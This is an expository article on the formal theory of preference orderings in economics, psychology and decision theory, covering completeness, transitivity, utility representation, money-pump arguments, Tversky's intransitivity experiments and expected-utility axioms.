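# Preference as an ordering relative to an evaluator: formal accounts in economics, psychology, decision theory and reward modelling

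## The preference relation and its parts

In economics, psychology and decision theory, a preference is a comparative evaluation in which someone ranks one thing above another, as in "Ana prefers tea to coffee at breakfast". Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, and decision theorists use them to work out what a rational choice would be. Psychologists study how people form and report them. AI developers collect them by asking people to compare pairs of chatbot responses, then use them to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. All four groups treat preference as an ordering, but they disagree about what it ranks, whose ordering it is, how far it may shift with circumstances, and whether it is a state of mind, a pattern of choices or a probability.

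The sentence about Ana has four parts. Tea and coffee are the alternatives, the things Ana ranks. Ana is the evaluator. Breakfast is the context, the circumstances in which the ranking holds. The verb gives the ordering, with tea above coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses almost the same form, "Agent A prefers X to Y", which includes the evaluator but not the context.

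Everyday speech is imprecise about the alternatives, the evaluator and the context. Ana could drink tea and coffee together, so a definite comparison requires "tea" to mean tea without coffee and "coffee" to mean coffee without tea. The evaluator can also be a group, such as a family, a committee or a pool of annotators (people who compare AI responses, often for pay), provided there is some way to attribute a ranking to the group. The context can include the time of day, the menu (the set of alternatives on offer) and the frame (the way someone presents them).

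A ≽ᵢₖ B means that evaluator i, in context k, ranks A at least as high as B. Most textbooks drop both indices. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), for example, uses x ≽ y. This is harmless when discussing one individual in one setting, but it causes problems when rankings are pooled across evaluators or contexts. Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee at breakfast but coffee to tea after lunch, and Ben prefers coffee to tea at breakfast. These preferences are consistent, but without the indices the record ranks tea above coffee and coffee above tea, which looks like a contradiction.

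One can also move the context into the alternatives, so that Ana ranks tea-at-breakfast, coffee-after-lunch and so on in one long list. This keeps the notation simple, but her breakfast and lunch rankings then cover different alternatives, so her choices at lunch cannot conflict with her choices at breakfast. From here on, ≽ without indices stands for the ranking of one evaluator in one context.

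### Ties, gaps and orderings

The relation ≽ is weak, meaning that it allows ties. Strict preference and indifference can both be defined from it. Ana strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when both hold. If neither holds, she has no ranking of the pair, which is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs has compared them and judged them equally good, while someone with no ranking has not reached a judgment, or cannot.

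Osborne and Rubinstein explain ≽ through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives A and B, the person chooses one of three answers: I prefer A, I prefer B, or I regard them as equally desirable. "I cannot compare them" is not an option. Completeness is the assumption that people can compare every pair, so that for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. If A and B are the same alternative, this gives A ≽ A, a property called reflexivity.

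Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If ≽ is transitive, so is strict preference. Suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Then A ≽ C by the transitivity of ≽. If C ≽ A also held, combining it with A ≽ B would give C ≽ B, which contradicts B ≻ C. Hence A ≻ C.

A preference relation can be transitive without being complete, or complete without being transitive, and Osborne and Rubinstein describe a simple rule that produces each case. In the first, a parent ranks one outing at least as high as another exactly when every child does. Suppose one child ranks the beach first, then the lake, then the museum, and the other ranks the lake first, then the beach, then the museum. The parent's relation puts both the beach and the lake above the museum but doesn't rank the beach and the lake against each other, so it is transitive but incomplete. In the second, a person compares flats by rent,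 light and distance, and ranks one flat above another when it is better on at least two of the three. If rent orders the flats a, b, c, light orders them b, c, a, and distance orders them c, a, b, then a ranks above b, b above c, and c above a. This relation is complete but not transitive.

A preference relation that is both complete and transitive is a weak ordering. A partial order is reflexive and transitive, may leave pairs unranked, and permits no ties between different alternatives (logicians call this last condition antisymmetry). The parent's ranking of outings is a partial order. Four of the types in the Stanford Encyclopedia's classification differ only in their treatment of ties and gaps:

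| Type | Defining properties | Ties between different alternatives | Unranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | reflexive, transitive | allowed | allowed |
| Partial order | reflexive, transitive, antisymmetric | excluded | allowed |
| Weak ordering | transitive, complete | allowed | excluded |
| Linear ordering | transitive, complete, antisymmetric | excluded | excluded |

Osborne and Rubinstein reserve the name "preference relation" for weak orderings, which are complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia also uses it for relations that lack one or both properties. The wider usage is more convenient because philosophers and economists still disagree about whether preferences must be complete and transitive, and that question should not be settled by definition.

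### Desire, betterness and choice

A preference compares two objects, while a desire needs only one. Ana can want tea without comparing it with anything. If she prefers tea to another drink, that doesn't show whether she likes either, since she may loathe both and still rank tea higher. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that their model captures statements like "I prefer a to b" but not "I love a and hate b".

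Philosophers have tried to define one-place notions, such as "good", in terms of two-place ones, such as "better". The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Brogan's 1919 definition, on which a thing is good if it is better than its negation. By the same reasoning, Ana wants tea if she prefers having it to not having it. In 1966, Chisholm and Sosa proposed that a state of affairs is good if it is better than some indifferent one, meaning one that is neither better nor worse than its own negation. The two definitions do not always agree, so a person's ranking alone does not determine what they count as good.

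Impersonal betterness is a relation between two objects that involves no evaluator. Someone who says that a just society is better than a rich one is usually not reporting a taste. "Better than" and "prefers" appear to obey the same structural rules, so the same logic serves for both. The formula A ≽ B therefore needs an evaluator index to show whether it represents Ana's attitude or a claim about value.

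Choice is an act, and it may not match a person's preference. Ana may prefer tea but pour coffee because she has run out of tea or picked up the wrong pot. Osborne and Rubinstein treat a preference as a mental attitude that a person can hold even where no choice is possible, for instance about the weather or what she would have done had she lived 3,000 years ago. They describe behaviour separately, with a choice function that assigns to every menu the alternative the person picks from it. To connect the two, they must assume that she has a preference relation, knows what is on the menu, and picks the alternative she ranks highest. Some economists reject this separation and construct preferences from choices, calling them revealed preferences.

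### Utility functions and what their numbers mean

A utility function u assigns a number to each alternative so that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). A preference relation on a finite set has a utility function if and only if it is a weak ordering. This is the simplest version of the ordinal representation theorem.

Half of the proof is immediate. Any two numbers are comparable, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so a relation that matches the order of some numbers must be complete and transitive. For the other half, Osborne and Rubinstein build the function by giving the lowest-ranked alternatives the number 1, setting them aside, giving the lowest of the remainder the number 2, and continuing until nothing is left. Each step is possible because a finite set with a weak ordering always has a lowest member, and the procedure ends because the set is finite.

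Suppose Ana ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice. The procedure gives juice 1, coffee 2 and tea 3. This assumes only that Ana's ranking matches the order of the numbers, not that she has the numbers in her head. Giving juice 1, coffee 2 and tea 100 matches her ranking equally well. In the first set, the step from coffee to tea is as large as the step from juice to coffee, and in the second it is 98 times as large. Since both sets represent the same ordering, the relative sizes of the steps are not facts about Ana.

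If u represents an ordering, so does any increasing function of u. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, illustrated this with a row of successively better positions, which one can number 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. On their account, nothing in a person's behaviour could be evidence for one numbering over the other.

People are most tempted to read more than a ranking into utility numbers when several people's preferences are involved. Suppose Ben ranks coffee first, juice second and tea third, while Ana ranks tea first, coffee second and juice third. If each person's choices get utilities of 3, 2 and 1, in order of preference, coffee has the highest total, with 5 against 4 for tea. If Ana's utilities are instead 100, 2 and 1, tea wins by 101 to 5, although neither person's preferences have changed. To give utility differences a meaning, theorists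 need further axioms and a richer set of alternatives, usually one that includes lotteries.

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that some weak orderings on infinite sets cannot be represented by any utility function. In one example, each alternative is a point (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the amount of tea in a cup and x₂ the amount of sugar, both between 0 and 1. The evaluator prefers the cup with more tea or, if the amounts of tea are equal, the cup with more sugar. So (0.3, 0.1) ≻ (0.2, 0.9) ≻ (0.2, 0.8). Economists call this ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. The ranking is complete and transitive.

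Suppose some function u did represent this ordering. For each amount of tea x, the cup (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so there is a gap between the numbers u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). If a is more tea than b, then (a, 0) ranks above (b, 1), so the whole gap for a lies above the gap for b, and no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains a rational number, that is, a fraction. Choosing one from each gap would pair every real number between 0 and 1 with a different fraction. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers in that interval than there are fractions, so this pairing is impossible and u cannot exist.

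The trouble comes from the continuum of possible amounts of tea, each with its own range of sugar, not from lexicographic ranking itself. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a filmgoer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. With 40 rows of 50 seats, the function 50r − c + 1 represents this ranking, where r is the row number and c the column number. It gives 1 to the worst seat and 2,000 to the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia's remark that a weak ordering may lack a utility function even on a finite set is therefore wrong.

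Debreu also showed that a weak ordering over bundles of goods has a continuous utility function if the ordering is itself continuous, meaning that sufficiently small changes to A and B never overturn a strict preference between them. The tea-and-sugar ranking is not continuous, because (0.5, 0.9) ranks above (0.5, 0.1), but removing even the tiniest amount of tea from the first cup reverses the order. That ranking is unusual but coherent, and it can be described without numbers. The economist Michael Mandler proved in 2020 that any weak ordering amounts to a lexicographic ranking by yes-or-no criteria, though the list of criteria may be infinite.

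### From pleasure to ordering

Economists were late to treat preference as an ordering. For the marginalists of the 1870s and 1880s, such as Jevons and Edgeworth, utility was an amount of pleasure, and to prefer one bundle of goods was to get more pleasure from it. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, recounts that Edgeworth hoped for an instrument that would measure pleasure. Irving Fisher noticed in 1892 that the theory of market equilibrium needed only the directions in which a consumer is indifferent. Vilfredo Pareto then argued that an observer can construct a scale of preferences from a person's conduct but cannot derive one particular utility function from that scale. Hicks and Allen rebuilt demand theory on that basis. They replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the quantity of one good that would just compensate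 a person for losing a little of another. This rate stays the same under any smooth increasing transformation of the utility numbers, because the transformation multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Preferences were still mental evaluations, however, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that even the newest theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept" and proposed to begin from choices alone. Osborne and Rubinstein credit the formal preference relation to Ragnar Frisch in 1926, and the first analysis of its numerical representation to Herman Wold in 1943.

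Meanwhile, psychologists were giving up on the inner measurements that older economics had relied on. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, declared that psychology aims to predict and control behaviour, and that introspection is not an essential part of its methods. Behaviourism dominated much of North American psychology from 1920 to 1960, according to Green's (1997) introduction to Watson's article. Lewin (1996), in *Economics and Psychology*, describes how psychologists and institutionalist economists attacked economics as unscientific, and how its defenders responded by professing behaviourism, which she considers a mistake. Psychologists later returned to measurement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers may be transformed. Any increasing function may be applied to an ordinal scale, just as it may to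 a utility function. The handbook chapter *Representational Measurement Theory* accepts the earlier critics' point that the classical models of measurement mostly did not suit psychological phenomena, but rejects their conclusion that sound psychological measurement is impossible. From about 1950, psychologists trained in mathematics and physics adapted those models, using the kind of argument that Debreu used for preferences. They stated what comparisons a person makes, then proved which numbers can represent them.

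## Whether preferences must be complete and transitive

No utility function can represent a person's ranking if it has gaps or cycles, so economists usually assume that preferences are complete and transitive. The assumption could be a simplification about how people behave, or a standard that rational people ought to meet. Either way, completeness is much harder to defend than transitivity.

### Gaps and ties

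Many choices do not require a complete ranking. Someone who prefers one of five desserts to the rest can order it without ranking the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps in a person's ranking by how many ways the person could fill them. If Ana has never tried one of two teas, her existing tastes may already determine which she would prefer, so there is only one way to fill the gap, and she could find it by tasting the tea. If she is choosing between two careers, there may be several ways, because she could rank either one higher after more thought and her present attitudes do not determine which. Other gaps cannot be filled, usually because the alternatives differ in ways that the person cannot weigh on one scale. In the encyclopedia's example, someone cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

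Assuming completeness does little harm with the teas, since Ana could discover the missing ranking. With the careers, an economist who insists on an answer will get one, but asking the question may have created the ranking rather than revealed it. With the pyramids and the panda, the assumption is false.

A gap in someone's preferences looks much like indifference from the outside, but philosophers tell them apart with a small-improvement test. Suppose Ana has two job offers, teaching (A) and translating (B), and ranks neither above the other. The school then adds £500 to the salary, and she prefers this improved offer, A⁺, to A. If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would also prefer A⁺ to B, because A⁺ ≻ A and A ~ B together imply A⁺ ≻ B when ≽ is transitive. If she still cannot rank A⁺ against B, her preferences have a gap between A and B.

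### Choosing without a complete ranking

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes the best alternatives on a menu from the maximal ones. An alternative is best if it ranks at least as high as every other alternative on the menu, and maximal if none ranks strictly above it. Every best alternative is maximal, but when some pairs are unranked, a maximal alternative need not be best. For the parent who goes by both children's rankings and so cannot rank the beach against the lake, neither outing is best but both are maximal. The parent can therefore rule out the museum and choose either the beach or the lake.

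Sen applies the distinction between best and maximal options to Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which to eat. If the ass has no ranking of the two haystacks, neither is best, but both are maximal. Starving is not maximal, because eating from either haystack is better.

If strict preference contains no cycles, every finite menu has a maximal alternative, meaning one to which no other alternative on the menu is strictly preferred. One can be found by starting at any alternative and repeatedly moving to a strictly preferred one. Without cycles, this search never returns to an alternative it has left, so on a finite menu it must stop, and it can only stop at a maximal alternative. An incomplete ranking can therefore guide choice, but if A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, the menu {A, B, C} has no maximal alternative.

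Incomplete rankings also have a numerical representation, although it takes more than one utility function. The idea is to use a set of functions and let A ≽ B hold exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every function u in the set. Where the functions disagree, there is a gap. For the parent, two functions are enough, one for each child:

| Outing | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 3 | 2 |
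| Lake | 2 | 3 |
| Museum | 1 | 1 |

A set of functions can represent any reflexive and transitive relation, so that A ≽ B holds exactly when no function in the set gives B a higher value than A. The set contains one function for each alternative Z, which gives X the value 1 if X ≽ Z and 0 otherwise. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A ranks at least as high as everything that B does, so no function gives B a higher value than A. If A ≽ B does not hold, the function for B gives B the value 1, by reflexivity, and A the value 0. The set therefore reproduces the relation exactly, including which pairs it leaves unranked.

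Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a person who does not rank every pair of lotteries, which offer prizes with stated probabilities, still has a utility function if the other standard axioms hold in a suitable form. Whenever A ≻ B, the function gives A a higher expected utility than B. The converse does not hold, because the function also assigns expected utilities to lotteries the person has not ranked against each other, so it does not show which pairs are unranked. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of utility functions. One lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. A theorist who gives up completeness therefore loses the convenience of a single number for each lottery but keeps most of the remaining mathematics.

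### Thresholds, sugar and pain

Transitivity can fail when differences are too small to notice. Suppose 1,000 cups of coffee are numbered C₀ to C₉₉₉ by the number of grains of sugar in each. Nobody can taste a one-grain difference, so a drinker who dislikes sweet coffee may well be indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between C₀ and C₉₉₉, but she strictly prefers C₀.

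R. Duncan Luce used a coffee example of this sort in 1956 to introduce the semiorder, a ranking with a threshold. In a semiorder, A ≻ B holds only when u(A) − u(B) exceeds some fixed amount δ, and differences of δ or less in either direction count as indifference. Let u(Cₙ) = −n and let δ be 50 grains. The drinker is then indifferent between C₀ and C₅₀, and between C₅₀ and C₁₀₀, but prefers C₀ to C₁₀₀, so her indifference is not transitive. Her strict preference is still transitive, because if A beats B by more than δ and B beats C by more than δ, then A beats C by more than 2δ. It therefore has no cycles, and every finite menu has a maximal cup.

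Thresholds create a problem for the small-improvement test. Let δ be 1, and suppose that u(A) = 0, u(B) = 0.9 and u(A⁺) = 1.2. Ana prefers A⁺ to A, but she is indifferent between A and B and between A⁺ and B. Under the test, her preferences would appear incomplete, when in fact she just doesn't notice differences of δ or less. A second improvement solves this problem. If A⁺⁺ ≻ A⁺ ≻ A, then u(A⁺⁺) exceeds u(A) by more than 2δ, so any B that does not rank above A must rank below A⁺⁺. If someone still cannot rank B after two noticeable improvements, a threshold cannot explain the gap in their preferences.

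A person who can't detect differences below some threshold can have cyclic preferences if she uses a second criterion to break ties. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone who likes sweet drinks but is trying to cut down on sugar. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in each case she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

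Warren Quinn's 1990 example of the self-torturer has the same structure, with much more at stake. A man carries an implanted device with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each step up adds negligible pain. Once a week he may stay where he is or advance one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back. Every week the money seems well worth the extra pain. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly return it all to be at 0 again. Luce's threshold alone cannot represent this, because the man strictly prefers advancing at each step and is not indifferent.

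One way out is to deny that any two neighbouring settings feel the same. Gustafsson gives the example of sugar: a cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, but a cup with two does not, so a person can tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with three. Settings on the dial differ in the same way. But the self-torturer can accept this and still think $10,000 is a good price for a difference he detects only by such comparisons. Quinn concluded that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there. On this view, the self-torturer's rationality depends on following a plan, and the main argument against cyclic preferences depends on whether a rational person may do that.

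### The money pump

Defenders of transitivity argue that cyclic preferences are irrational because they can lead a person to pay for something she could have kept for nothing. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She walks into a shop with A and pays the dealer 10 cents to swap it for C. She then pays another 10 cents to swap C for B, and another 10 to swap B for A. She now has the stamp she came in with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again.

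The scheme works only if the collector will pay something at every step, whatever she has already paid. She might prefer C to A but refuse to pay a cent for it. Gustafsson replies that a person who strictly prefers one thing to another does so by some margin, so she would accept some loss, perhaps tiny, to get it. That is less obvious for someone who cares only about things that come in whole units. For such a person, he replaces the sure loss with a small chance of a loss, so the dealer makes money only some of the time but risks nothing.

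A collector who knows which offers are coming can avoid the standard money pump by thinking ahead. She can see that if she accepts the second offer, she will also accept the third and end up with A and 30 cents less. If she declines the second offer, she keeps C, for which she has paid 10 cents. She prefers that outcome, so she declines and leaves with a stamp she likes better than the one she brought.

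In 2020, Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works even on a collector who plans ahead. The dealer announces three offers in advance and will leave as soon as the collector accepts one. The first is to keep A for 10 cents, the second is to swap A for B at no charge, and the third is to swap A for C at no charge. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B, and she prefers A to B even at a cost of 10 cents, so she pays. In effect, she pays the dealer not to make offers that she knows she would accept, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three.

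This version needs only one payment, which also eases the worry about willingness to pay. And because each choice her reasoning recommends ends the dealings, she does not have to assume she would still reason well after making a mistake.

Arif Ahmed proposed in 2017 that a rational person avoids, where possible, any option that may lead to a result she would reject if she could choose directly from all the available results. The collector would never choose A less 10 cents when she could have A itself, so under this rule she turns down the first offer and avoids the pump. Gustafsson answers that her refusal is irrational by the same backward reasoning as before. Ahmed replies that she still keeps her money. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether her preferences are rational, and he constructs a more elaborate pump, with chance events, in which people who follow Ahmed's rule also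 pay.

The collector could instead redescribe the outcomes. She could say that she prefers B to paying 10 cents for A when she could have had A free, but that she would otherwise rather pay 10 cents for A than have B. Gustafsson objects that, with no limit on such descriptions, every sequence of choices would count as consistent. He would treat two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them.

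The dispute over refusal rests on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether an option is rational depends only on what the person can still reach, not on what she has passed up. Quinn's advice to the self-torturer conflicts with it, because at the planned stopping point the man has the same two options as in any other week, and only his earlier plan gives him a reason to stop.

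The principle matters even more for gaps, since Gustafsson believes that money pumps also support completeness. Suppose Ana holds the improved teaching job A⁺ and has no ranking between it and translating (B), or between translating and the original teaching job A. She may swap A⁺ for B, and later B for A, without acting against a preference, and end up with a job she ranks below A⁺. But her gaps only permit these swaps, whereas the collector's cyclic preferences lead her to make each trade. Ana can protect herself by never accepting a job that ranks below one she has already given up. This rule violates Decision-Tree Separability because it considers options that are no longer available, but it is hard to see what is unreasonable about it. Money pumps therefore make a fairly strong case against cycles but a weak one against gaps.

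### Transitivity as part of the meaning of "prefers"

Donald Davidson argued in 1976 that we should interpret "prefers" as transitive, rather than treat transitivity as a rule that preferences might break. He compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what anyone meant by measuring length with numbers, so we interpret the phrase as transitive. On this view, an observer who finds a cycle in someone's preferences has misdescribed either the alternatives or the person's attitudes.

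In 1976 Davidson allowed that someone might find another use for the numbers, and Wayne Shafer had already found one in 1974. Shafer attached a number v(A, B) to each pair of alternatives, positive if the person prefers A to B and negative if she prefers B to A. Her preferences form a cycle if v(A, B), v(B, C) and v(C, A) are all positive, which Shafer's account permits. If v(A, B) always equals u(A) − u(B) for some utility function u, her preferences are transitive, but otherwise they may not be. Economists have since used such functions to model regret, where the appeal of a gamble depends on which gamble the person turned down. Cyclic preferences are therefore at least intelligible, though it takes experiments to find out whether anyone has them.

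### Cycles in the laboratory

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles deliberately. He designed five gambles in which the chance of winning rose as the prize fell:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

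Each card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose the better odds. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It ranks options by one attribute first, but ignores differences in that attribute that fall below a threshold.

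Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a screening session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember earlier answers. They could not report a tie. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

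People gave different answers to the same question on different occasions, so Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time. Six of the eight students had cyclic preferences by this measure, and his statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another explained that he took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. When asked, he said he did not think this might make his choices intransitive, but he was not sure.

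The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern in a short test with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability. He also found cycles when students chose between imaginary college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. When Tversky showed one student his own cycle, the student said he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky described the rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

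Tversky traced such cycles to the way people compare things that have several attributes. They may take the attributes one at a time, judge how much each difference matters, and add up the results. He proved that with three or more attributes, this procedure guarantees transitive preferences only if the weight a person gives to a difference is strictly proportional to its size. Scoring each alternative separately would then give the same ranking. Any other weighting, such as ignoring small differences, produces a cycle among some possible alternatives.

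His measure, however, describes averages, and Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) use an invented case in *Transitivity of Preferences* to show how averages can mislead. Three times a week, a student offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places: an alumni centre, a library and a coffee shop. She always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she therefore ranks the alumni centre first, the library second and the coffee shop third. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, just as the majority votes of three people with those rankings would, although her preferences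 are not cyclic on any single day.

They therefore tested instead whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings, one on each occasion. If she ranks A above B on a share p of occasions, and B above C on a share q, then she does both on at least p + q − 1 of them. Because each ranking is transitive, she must choose A over C at least that often. Tversky's student with the 85% figures chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so under such a mixture he should choose a over e at least 30% of the time, or six times out of 20. He did so three times (15%). Chance could easily account for a shortfall of that size, and even a test of all his violations together gave a p-value of 0.34.

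Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one such condition, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already reported in 1985 that, with the correct statistics, only one of the cycles in the majority choices of Tversky's students was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and 20 choices per pair. Only one student departed significantly from a mixture of transitive rankings, in two of the three sets. In simulations, their test detected about 77% of randomly generated violations, but it would miss more of the mild ones, and people might produce mild cycles if they ignore differences below some threshold. The students also had to choose one gamble from each pair, which hides ties and gaps in their preferences, so these experiments cannot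 test transitivity separately from completeness.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists three failed attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern, including one by Regenwetter and colleagues. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals' majority choices formed cycles in the direction Tversky had predicted. These findings are compatible, since someone's majority choices can form a cycle without a cyclic preference, as the advisor's case shows. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questioned the mixture test, which assumes that people draw a new ranking for every choice. In his own models, people hold a true preference for longer and sometimes make errors in reporting it.

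Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, tried to use response times to separate preferences from noise in people's choices. People choose more slowly and make more mistakes when they are close to indifference, so mistakes tend to be slow. Suppose someone chooses A over B more often than the reverse, and this remains true when only choices made within a time limit are counted, whatever the limit. The paper proves that her underlying preference must then favour A, however the noise is distributed, provided that it averages out to zero and that stronger preferences produce faster choices.

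They applied this test to two earlier experiments with 60 and 30 participants. The test was inconclusive in many cases. One participant chose the first of three gambles over the second 55% of the time, the second over the third 80%, and the third over the first 60%, which is a cycle by Tversky's measure, but the response times did not confirm the last of these preferences. Where the test settled every preference around a loop of gambles, the preferences were cyclic in 19% of cases in one experiment and 14% in the other. In these cycles, people typically accepted a series of slightly smaller prizes for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds to get the original prize back.

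This is the best evidence so far that some people have cycles in their underlying preferences, and not just in their averaged choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider the debate settled, but their theorem applies to a person's true choice probabilities and response times, which the smaller experiment had to estimate from 20 choices per pair. One of the cycles they confirm includes a preference that the participant expressed in 12 of 20 choices. Someone with no preference would choose that option at least 12 times about a quarter of the time. Even if every cycle they found is real, more than four-fifths of the loops their test could settle were transitive.

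## What is ranked: bundles, lotteries, acts and propositions

Suppose Ana ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice. This ranking gives only the order of the drinks. If she also ranks gambles over them, a theorist can work out how strongly she prefers tea to coffee compared with coffee to juice. If she ranks acts whose results depend on the weather, the theorist can work out how likely she thinks rain is. The information a ranking gives therefore depends on the kind of thing ranked, which may be a bundle of goods, a gamble, an act, a proposition or, for AI developers, a chatbot response or a whole trajectory (a sequence of actions). More informative rankings also require stronger assumptions about the person doing the ranking.

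### Bundles of goods

Economists usually treat the alternatives as bundles of goods, which are lists of quantities such as two loaves and three apples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people care about what they can get from goods, not about the goods themselves. Someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, for example, depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

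Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976, first published in 1966) assumed instead that each good has several characteristics in fixed proportions, and that consumers have preferences over the characteristics. Suppose a cup of coffee supplies two units of caffeine, a glass of lemonade supplies three units of sweetness, and a new brand of cola supplies both. A ranking of bundles of coffee and lemonade doesn't include the cola, but a ranking of amounts of caffeine and sweetness determines its place, because anyone who cares only about those two characteristics will be indifferent between the cola and a coffee plus a lemonade.

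The assumption of fixed proportions suits cola better than wood, which a household can either burn for warmth or use for shelter. Economists have tried to describe what each household makes from its goods, but such descriptions are hard to establish. Another approach is to rank whole states of affairs. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes Kenneth Arrow, who held that the description of an alternative must include "everything that matters to the agent". Ana, for example, would rank tea-at-breakfast instead of tea. This removes the ambiguity, but an economist can no longer read the alternatives off a till receipt.

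### Lotteries and the size of a preference

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, developing an idea of Frank Ramsey's, showed in 1944 how to get more than an order from preferences by letting people rank lotteries. Let pA + (1 − p)C stand for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, and the other two concern chances:

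- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
- **Independence:** for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

They also assumed that only the overall chances matter. A coin toss for a ticket with a one-in-two chance of winning counts as a one-in-four chance of winning. The assumption excludes people who enjoy the suspense of a second draw.

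A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that, for a finite set of outcomes, a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is some utility function u for which ranking all lotteries by expected utility matches those preferences.

To find Ana's utility function, we assign a utility of 1 to her best outcome, tea, and 0 to her worst, juice. We then offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with probability p and juice otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and the coffee if p is close to 0. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, the utility of coffee must equal the lottery's expected utility, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

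The proof of the theorem applies this procedure to every outcome. Continuity implies that Ana is indifferent between each outcome and some lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence implies that replacing every prize in a lottery with its equivalent does not change the lottery's rank. The result is a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that Ana prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

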